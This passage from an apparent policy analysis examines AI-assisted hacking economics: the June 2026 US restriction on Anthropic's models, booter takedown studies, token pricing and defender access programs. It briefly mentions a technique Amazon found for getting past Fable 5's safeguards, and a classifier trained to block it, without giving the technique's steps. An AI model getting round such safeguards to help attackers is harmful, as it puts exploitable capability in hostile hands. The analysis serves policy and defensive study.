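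Amazon's findings reached the government. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration was alarmed by a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and by worries about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

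The directive required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos told Axios that the order set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings. She wrote that they involved prompts for defensive work and did not amount to mass exploitation of the model.

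Anthropic's tests also suggest that the order removed little that attackers could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

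The tests cover only what Amazon reported, though. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had the same ability, but no tester had done so by the end of June.

The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available to everyone again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

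Nobody seems to have measured whether attacks fell during those 19 days, and a fall would have been hard to detect. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order arrived, so few attackers could have depended on it. If 5% of AI-assisted breaches had already involved Fable 5, and the attackers behind them became a third less successful after returning to an older model, total breaches would have fallen by less than 2%. By comparison, many companies in Reuters' survey reported increases of 30 to 100% in a single month that autumn.

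The episode shows that a government can take a closed model away from the whole world within hours, which it cannot do with an open-weight model. But a ban based on nationality, applied as written, would probably miss many attackers, because they use stolen accounts and resellers.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

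Neither delay took anything away from attackers. Anthropic's current models remain available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The weights stay where they are, under tighter security, and monitoring continues. Monitoring may improve, because Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Of the five events in the table, a delay is the least likely to help attackers, because it holds back new abilities without breaking up the organisation that monitors existing models.

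Anthropic's training delay keeps attackers from a better model only until a rival sells one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An attacker who wanted a better model than Anthropic's current ones could therefore probably get it from another company within months.

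Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 5.7 months. By a rough calculation at that rate, if every company waited six weeks, models would handle tasks about 15% shorter than they otherwise would at the same date. If the leading provider closed and its nearest rival were three months behind, the best available model would handle tasks about 30% shorter until the rival caught up.

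A provider's closure might slow its rivals, since they would face less competition, but they could also hire its researchers. ABC News reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If AI is doing more of the research, the loss of one company's staff may slow the others less than it once would have.

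Other companies have held back too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after the July break-in at Hugging Face. These pauses are voluntary, and competition limits how long they can last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favours slowing AI development but considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

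### When Anthropic rationed Fable 5

Fable 5's return in July 2026 is the closest thing to a test of rationing, although Anthropic was short of computing capacity rather than money. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, after which Anthropic planned to charge them based on usage. Techzine reports that Anthropic postponed the change and promised to restore Fable 5 to subscription plans when it had enough capacity.

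OpenAI took advantage of the uncertainty by temporarily removing the five-hour usage limit on several of its paid plans. Willison remarked on July 12 that OpenAI was winning users because nobody knew how long Fable access would last. That is one programmer's impression, but it is what one would expect when a rival has spare capacity. An attacker with a Claude subscription could have switched to OpenAI's plan that week and got more computing for the same fee.

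Rationing would limit attackers much more if all providers did it together. They might have to if chips ran short everywhere or investors stopped funding the whole industry.

### What happened when police closed criminal services

Police have been removing cheap criminal tools for years, and the best-studied cases involve booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a target with so much traffic that it stops working. Using a booter takes no skill, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited attacks.

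Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied the largest operation against booters. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then in business, and police in the US and UK arrested several operators. Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023. The researchers worked with the police and ran the page that visitors to the seized sites saw, so they could follow users looking for a replacement.

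They counted attacks in four ways. Two networks of decoy computers, Hopscotch and AmpPot, recorded attempts to misuse them in attacks. The security company Netscout supplied alerts from its customers, and many booters publish their own totals. The researchers then fitted a model to the weekly counts:

log(expected attacks) = trend + season + β × takedown

The takedown variable is 1 in the weeks when the seizures might have had an effect and 0 otherwise. For the Hopscotch data, β was −0.50. Since *e*^−0.50 is about 0.61, there were 39% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season. The last column of the table converts each β in this way.

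| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | After | Fall in the raw count | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters mostly use | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20 to 40%. It lasted six weeks at most, and the seizures of May 2023 had no clear effect. The true effect may be smaller, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Two of the four sources showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers also chose the length of the affected period partly by what fitted the data, which could exaggerate the effect.

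Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 of those seized in May returned, and operators whose sites had been seized before typically had a new domain working an hour after registering it. The revived sites had lost 80 to 90% of their visitors, yet the number of attacks recovered, probably because new booters took over much of the business. Customers also knew of other booters, since at least a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both operations.

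The effects were also short-lived in earlier cases. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers around the FBI's seizure of 15 booter sites in December 2018. It found only a temporary fall, and one booter soon returned under a new domain. Vu and colleagues also mention the ransomware group LockBit, which resurfaced a week after an international police operation against it.

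A cheaper measure worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Fear of getting caught seems to have deterred some customers whom the loss of a website did not. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has less reason to fear getting caught than one who uses a monitored service.

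### How far the comparison holds

A frontier model is much harder to replace than a booter, which an operator can put back online in an afternoon. Training a model takes months and a great deal of money. If attackers needed that particular model, they would be without it for much longer than six weeks.

Attackers who lost an AI provider would have substitutes from the first day, because rival providers openly sell comparable models and open-weight models are already on the internet. They could legally sign up with another provider and use its models at least until it noticed the misuse. When police seized the sites of booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, customers had to find a new criminal supplier while police were setting up fake sites to catch them. The seizures also came with arrests and warnings, whereas a provider's bankruptcy wouldn't frighten attackers.

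Decoy computers have counted denial-of-service attacks for years, so researchers could see a fall of a fifth or more and tell when it ended. But nobody has a comparable count of AI-assisted attacks, so a similar fall after a provider closed might go unnoticed.

An invented example shows how the opposing effects could combine. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted breaches a month, and 400 of them involve the provider that closes. Attackers responsible for 240 of the 400 move to a rival's model and do just as well. Those responsible for another 120 switch to open-weight models and succeed half as often, causing 60 breaches. The remaining 40 breaches never happen. The monthly total falls to 900, then rises to 960 once open-weight models catch up.

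If the provider's bans and warnings had been preventing 50 breaches a month and no one took over that work, the total would be 950 at first and later 1,010, slightly more than before the closure. If the weights leaked during the bankruptcy, attackers would not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, and the total could pass 1,000 straight away.

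## What dearer access would do to defenders and security researchers

A general rise in token prices could make organisations either safer or less safe, because defenders use the same models as attackers. Large companies would probably keep testing their software even if prices doubled. Bug hunters who live on small rewards and security teams with fixed budgets would cut back sooner. Giving verified defenders cheaper or stronger models avoids this problem, but it lets AI companies decide who gets the best protection.

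### Why the gap between the two sides matters

A flaw leads to a break-in only if the developer misses it and an attacker finds it. If a program has several flaws and the chances are independent, then:

chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − share the developer misses × share the attacker finds)^number of flaws

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, the developer has a 10% chance of missing each one, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one the developer missed. The chance of a break-in is then 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If tokens become more expensive and the attacker searches less, that chance falls, provided the developer still misses only 10%.

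| Response to the price rise | Developer misses | Attacker finds | Chance of a break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side cuts back | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Only the attacker cuts back | 10% | 40% | 56% |
| The developer cuts back a little too | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| The developer cuts back a lot | 20% | 40% | 81% |

The price rise does harm once the developer misses more than 12.5% of the flaws. In practice, the developer's and the attacker's chances of finding a flaw are not independent, because their models tend to find the same easy flaws. This helps the developer, who removes the flaws an attacker would have found first.

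### What defenders pay for tokens

The security company Palo Alto Networks was among the first to test its own code with Claude Mythos Preview. Parekh's *Anthropic Mythos earning mythic Cybersecurity pricing* quotes a report by The Information that the company quickly used more than $1 million worth of tokens. In about three weeks, the company found over two dozen critical flaws, roughly five times its usual number. That is about $40,000 per critical flaw. Another tester said a couple of weeks' use could cost millions.

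Palo Alto Networks didn't have to pay, because Anthropic was subsidising early testers. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, the same number of tokens would now cost about $400,000. The company has also found that it can save money by having Mythos plan an attack on its own software and a cheaper model carry it out.

*Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) reports that by mid-May the company where Klarich is product chief had scanned more than 130 products with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had found 75 flaws and had patches ready for all the important ones. The company sells AI defence services. Such a company could afford to pay double for model access, especially since a serious flaw in its products would put its customers at risk.

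Many other defenders rely on credits. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The full $100 million would pay for about 100 tests as large as the $1 million one. In August 2026, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

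If token prices doubled, $100 million in credits would buy half as much work. But Anthropic could double the credits without using more computing than it had planned. That computing would cost it about $15 million at its estimated average margin of 85%, or more if Mythos Preview is unusually expensive to run.

Besides finding flaws, security teams use models to investigate alerts. SecurityWeek's *The AI Token Costs That Can Break Cybersecurity* roughly estimates that sorting one alert might take 1,000 tokens, a guided investigation 20,000 to 50,000, and a complex investigation by an agent several million. A marketing executive at a security company wrote the article and recommends that customers run AI on their own hardware.

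Suppose a company uses AI each day to sort 10,000 alerts at 1,000 tokens each, run 200 guided investigations at 50,000 tokens each, and run 20 agent investigations at 5 million tokens each. At $2 per million tokens, the input price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the daily bill is $240, including $200 for the agent investigations. If the price doubled and the budget stayed the same, the team could still sort every alert and run every guided investigation, but it could afford only eight of the 20 agent investigations. With fewer investigations, an intruder who set off a minor alert would be more likely to go unnoticed.

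### Bug hunters and unpaid maintainers

Independent bug hunters search other people's software for flaws and earn a bounty when the developer accepts a report. Google alone paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. A bug hunter's profit depends on the token price much as an attacker's does.

The same paper gives figures from Anthropic's work on Firefox, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, or about one in five. Suppose a bug hunter with the same success rate spends $100 on tokens and $100 of time on each report, and the bounty is $1,400. Five reports cost $1,000 and earn one bounty on average, leaving a profit of $400. If token prices double, the five reports cost $1,500 and the bug hunter loses $100.

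A criminal with the same costs who could make $3,000 from the flaw would still make a $1,500 profit. Where crime pays better than reporting, a general price rise makes honest searchers quit first. Developers could prevent that by raising their bounties, but a volunteer project may have no money for bounties.

Most open-source software depends on maintainers, the people who review changes and publish new versions, often without pay. They may be unable to afford large scans of their own code, yet they have to deal with the reports from other people's scans. A single plausible report can take hours to check, even if it is wrong. Higher token prices might spare maintainers some worthless reports, but anyone can still generate those with a cheap open-weight model, and the more useful reports tend to come from the expensive models.

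### Checking, fixing and installing

The bugonomics paper divides the cost of a defensive campaign into five parts:

total cost = finding + checking + proving the impact + preparing a fix + reviewing and releasing it

Tokens make up most of the cost of finding flaws, but people do much of the other work, such as checking reports. The paper estimates that checking each of the 112 Firefox reports would take half an hour to two hours and cost $100 to $250 an hour, for a total of $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. The estimate is illustrative because Mozilla did not publish the hours.

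If a defender spends $500 on tokens to find a flaw and $1,500 on labour for everything else, doubling the token price raises the total by 25%, to $2,500. The operator of the campaign against online shops spent about $50 on tokens and perhaps $10 worth of time per breach, so the same doubling would raise that total by 83%, to $110. A general price rise can therefore increase an attacker's costs by a larger percentage than a defender's, even when the attacker still spends far less.

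Human work also limits how fast open-source software is repaired. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that outside experts and its own staff had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were in fact high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

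Progress was still slow after almost five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger and found this:

| Stage | Number | Share of all findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings by Claude models | 26,153 | 100% |
| Entered in the public ledger | 2,736 | 10.5% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |

Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher figure of 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Claude rated 92% of the findings high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51% of the same findings. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic would not release the details. Some delay is normal, because researchers usually give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw.

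More than 23,000 findings are still outside the ledger, so maintainers would have enough work for years even if Anthropic stopped scanning open-source code now. A higher price for finding flaws would do little immediate damage to open-source projects. A higher price for using models to check reports and write patches would do more, because too little of that work is being done.

Companies fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes a possible future in which developers use AI to find and fix flaws before every release. If that happens, token prices will matter more to defenders than they do now, although a patch will still protect only the people who install it.

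### The proof-of-work argument

In April 2026 the writer Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that security was becoming a spending contest, which defenders win only by spending more tokens on finding exploits than attackers spend on using them. He based this on AISI's tests, in which models got further with larger budgets. The proof of work in the title is the system by which computers compete to add records to Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies. They make vast numbers of guesses, and whoever has the most computing power wins most often.

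Breunig's figure of $12,500 for each of AISI's attempts is too high, because it prices every token as output, while most of an agent's tokens are input, which is cheaper. But Breunig's argument does not depend on the exact price, and later results support its premise. Crosley notes in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's 32-step range by July.

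Breunig says that the market value of an exploit fixes the cost of defence. If so, a general price rise would reduce how much attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities without changing what defenders spend. Suppose an exploit is worth $100,000 to an attacker. At $1 per million tokens, the attacker can use up to 100 billion tokens before losing money, and the defender needs to spend $100,000 to match that. At $2 per million, the attacker can afford only 50 billion tokens, but matching them still costs the defender $100,000.

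A difference in the price each side pays per token matters much more. If an attacker spends $100,000 on stolen tokens at a tenth of the list price, a defender paying the list price has to spend $1 million to keep up. If the attacker spends the same amount at full price and the defender gets a 50% discount, the defender needs only $50,000.

The programmer antirez objects that searching for flaws is unlike proof of work. More guesses always improve the odds of solving a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a program contains a limited number of flaws, and a model may be unable to understand some of them however often it tries. Suppose a model is able to find 20 flaws in a program and has a 10% chance of finding each one per run:

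| Runs | Flaws found on average |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 13.0 |
| 25 | 18.6 |
| 50 | 19.9 |

If the price doubles, a defender who could afford 50 runs finds about one fewer flaw, while one who could afford only ten runs finds almost five fewer. Neither defender finds flaws that are beyond the model's ability, at either price.

antirez concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than bigger budgets. The example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which antirez says weak models never truly understand, although one did work it out in Fort's test at AISLE. AISI's Zero Energy test, which GPT-6.2 Astra passed and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, supports the broader point.

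### What a simple spending contest leaves out

Defenders know their own software better than outsiders do, because they have the source code and know how the parts should work together. This can save them a lot of tokens. In Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), Klarich said that about 30% of the models' findings were false alarms, but that the rate varied widely with the information researchers supplied. Defenders have less of an advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

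A developer can also fix a flaw once for every user. If Palo Alto Networks' $1 million of testing protects 20,000 customers, it costs $50 per customer, about as much as the shop campaign's operator spent on tokens for a single breach. Breunig makes a similar point about open-source software, where many companies can share the cost of searching for flaws. But popular software is more valuable to attackers, so they will spend more on it.

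However, an attacker needs only one way in, so a developer who fixes 19 of 20 flaws may still be hacked through the last one. Attackers who don't care whom they rob can also move on from difficult targets, as the operator of the shop campaign did.

That operator spent only about $4 per site, so by Breunig's rule a shop could have matched the attacker for about the same amount. But a small shop may have nobody to run the scan or act on the results, and a change in token prices wouldn't alter that.

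### A model with separate costs for each side

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest between one attacker and one defender. The attacker uses an amount *a* of AI at a cost of c_a per unit, plus a fixed cost *F* for starting to use AI at all. The defender uses an amount *d* at a cost of c_d per unit. The chance of a breach is:

q = q₀h(a) ÷ [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a) × d × s)]

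Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI. The attacker's strength, h(a), starts at 1 and grows as the attacker uses more AI. The defender has information *s* about attacks, and each unit of defensive AI has effectiveness δ(a). This effectiveness falls as attackers use more AI, because they aim it at whatever defences they meet. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount.

Suppose q₀ is 10% and AI doubles the attacker's strength. The chance of a breach rises to 18%. If the defender then uses enough AI to make δ(a) × d × s equal to 1, the chance returns to 10%. If the attacker's AI makes those defences half as effective, the chance falls only to 13%.

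Each side keeps adding AI until another unit costs more than it is worth. If a breach is worth *B* to the attacker and costs the defender *V*, then, when both sides use some AI:

B × increase in q from one more unit of attacking AI = c_a

V × decrease in q from one more unit of defensive AI = c_d

Dividing the first equation by the second gives:

R = (c_a ÷ c_d) × (V ÷ B)

*R* is how much the attacker's last unit of AI changes the chance of a breach, compared with the defender's last unit. If both costs double, *R* stays the same. The number of breaches can still change, as another of Bono's equations makes clear. When the defender chooses the best amount of AI:

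q = √[q₀ × c_d × h(a) ÷ (V × (1 − q₀) × δ(a) × s)]

Take a starting chance of 10%.

| What happens to costs | Attacker's response | Chance of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the defender's cost doubles | None | 14.1% |
| Both costs double | h(a) ÷ δ(a) falls by a third | 11.5% |
| Both costs double | h(a) ÷ δ(a) falls by 60% | 8.9% |
| Only the attacker's cost doubles | h(a) ÷ δ(a) falls by a third | 8.2% |

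When both costs double, breaches decrease only if the attacker cuts back enough to reduce h(a) ÷ δ(a) by more than half. If prices rose so far that both sides stopped using AI, the chance of a breach would return to q₀. That would be an improvement only if AI had been helping attackers more than defenders.

Doubling the token price would raise each side's costs by the share it spends on tokens. If tokens make up half of the attacker's costs and a fifth of the defender's, the attacker's costs rise by 50% and the defender's by 20%, which favours the defender. An attacker who uses stolen tokens may see no increase.

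Bono assumes that *F*, the fixed cost of starting to use AI, is close to zero today, so attackers use AI whatever the defender does. Higher token prices would not change *F*, but identity checks and bans could raise it. An attacker who needed only a little AI might then decide not to use it.

These results depend on the shape of the equations. Bono does not estimate h(a) or δ(a) from real attacks, so the model cannot predict which row of the table would apply. It also has only one defender, whereas real attackers can switch to another target. In an informal extension, Bono argues that companies spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information about attacks. Protecting one company partly pushes attacks onto others, while sharing information helps everyone.

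### A model in which defenders copy each other

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, model 100 attackers and 100 defenders. Attackers choose whether to attack, and defenders choose between strong, expensive AI protection and a weak, cheap kind. Each tends to copy others who are doing better. The main example uses these values:

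| | Strong defence | Weak defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender's cost | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Defender's benefit from staying secure | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Defender's loss from a successful attack | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Chance of stopping an attack | 82% | 75% |
| Attacker's cost | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Attacker's gain from a successful attack | 1.90 | 1.60 |

An attacker earns 0.30 on average (0.25 × 1.60 − 0.10) from attacking a weak defender and loses 0.51 from attacking a strong one. Everyone would be safer from attack with strong defence, but a defender under attack earns more with weak defence (0.188) than with strong (0.165). Defenders drift towards weak defence as a result, and attackers keep attacking.

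Doubling every cost makes this worse. The price difference between strong and weak defence grows from 0.21 to 0.42, while attacking a weak defender still earns 0.20. Attackers would give up only if their costs quadrupled. If only defenders' costs rose, defenders would keep their weak defence and pay more for it. But if strong defence alone became 6% cheaper, it would pay better than weak defence, and attacks would stop being profitable once defenders switched.

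A simpler version of the game, in which defenders either protect themselves or don't, gives the opposite result for a general price rise. Attacking a protected target costs 0.41 and brings in 0.67 on average, so it becomes unprofitable when costs double. Protection costs 0.20 and is worth 0.46 to a defender under attack, so it is still worthwhile at double the cost. The result depends on which side has the smaller margin. Real attackers may have a much larger margin than in this example, since the shop campaign could perhaps have survived a price rise of almost 15 times.

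Bashir and colleagues then add a subsidy that covers the full cost of strong defence for a few defenders who always use it. Across 10,000 games with random values, subsidising six defenders out of 100 reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 13.4% to 8.8%, a fall of 34%. Six defenders who always used strong defence without a subsidy reduced it to 10.8%.

The subsidy works so well because of a questionable assumption that its value is spread over the average payoff everyone sees from strong defence, including defenders who receive nothing. A real company that worked out its own costs would have no reason to count someone else's subsidy. In the main example, the payoff from strong defence under attack is 0.022 lower than the payoff from weak defence. Subsidising five defenders adds only 0.0205 to the average, but subsidising six adds 0.0246, which is enough to make strong defence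 the better choice.

The subsidy also improves defenders' welfare less than it seems to. With ten committed defenders, it raises the average defender's payoff from 0.274 to 0.315. That gain of 0.041 is exactly the value of the subsidy spread over 100 defenders, and the calculation leaves out the cost to whoever pays for it. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers do not adapt and that their model of the subsidy is simplified.

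### Cheaper or stronger models for verified defenders

Both models suggest that lowering the cost of good defence is safer than raising everyone's costs. AI companies already do this by giving some defenders credits and by letting some use stronger models, or the same models with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic first gave access to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and added roughly 150 in June. Its current Cyber Verification Program, which opened in October, has three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI also vets researchers and organisations before giving them its most capable security models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

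A verified customer who gets tokens at half price can resell them at a profit, and a thief can steal credits. Access to a stronger model gives defenders a head start that attackers cannot simply buy, but only until a similar model becomes widely available. Defenders whose main problem is a shortage of people to write and review patches may benefit more from money for staff than from cheaper tokens or a stronger model.

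A serious objection to selective access is that it is unfair. Surnow argues in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for CSIS, that it favours large American companies. Smaller firms may not qualify, and those that do may be unable to afford the tokens or the staff. Foreign firms also depend on decisions in Washington, as the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models showed. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, a process that favours those with good connections.

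Anthropic says in its defence that it started with software that many others rely on. It estimates that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. A small company benefits when the maker of its software fixes a flaw, even if the company never uses the model. But that fix doesn't help with the company's own mistakes, such as leaving a control panel open to the internet. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced models.

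It is difficult to verify so many people. A bank can prove who it is more easily than an independent researcher who works under a pseudonym, so strict rules would exclude some of the best bug hunters. Relaxing the rules would let in attackers, who already pose as security testers. Providers also learn little from an identity check about what a customer will do next or who else can use the account.

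If a provider verified 100,000 defenders and one in 1,000 lost control of an account, 100 attackers could gain access to a model with fewer safeguards. Surnow notes that reports of unauthorised use of Mythos emerged even when very few organisations had access to it.

Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan customers' systems for flaws, so that a small firm gets the results without direct access to the model. This would reduce the number of accounts to protect. But the scanning company would hold a list of every customer's unfixed flaws, and each customer would still need someone to fix them.
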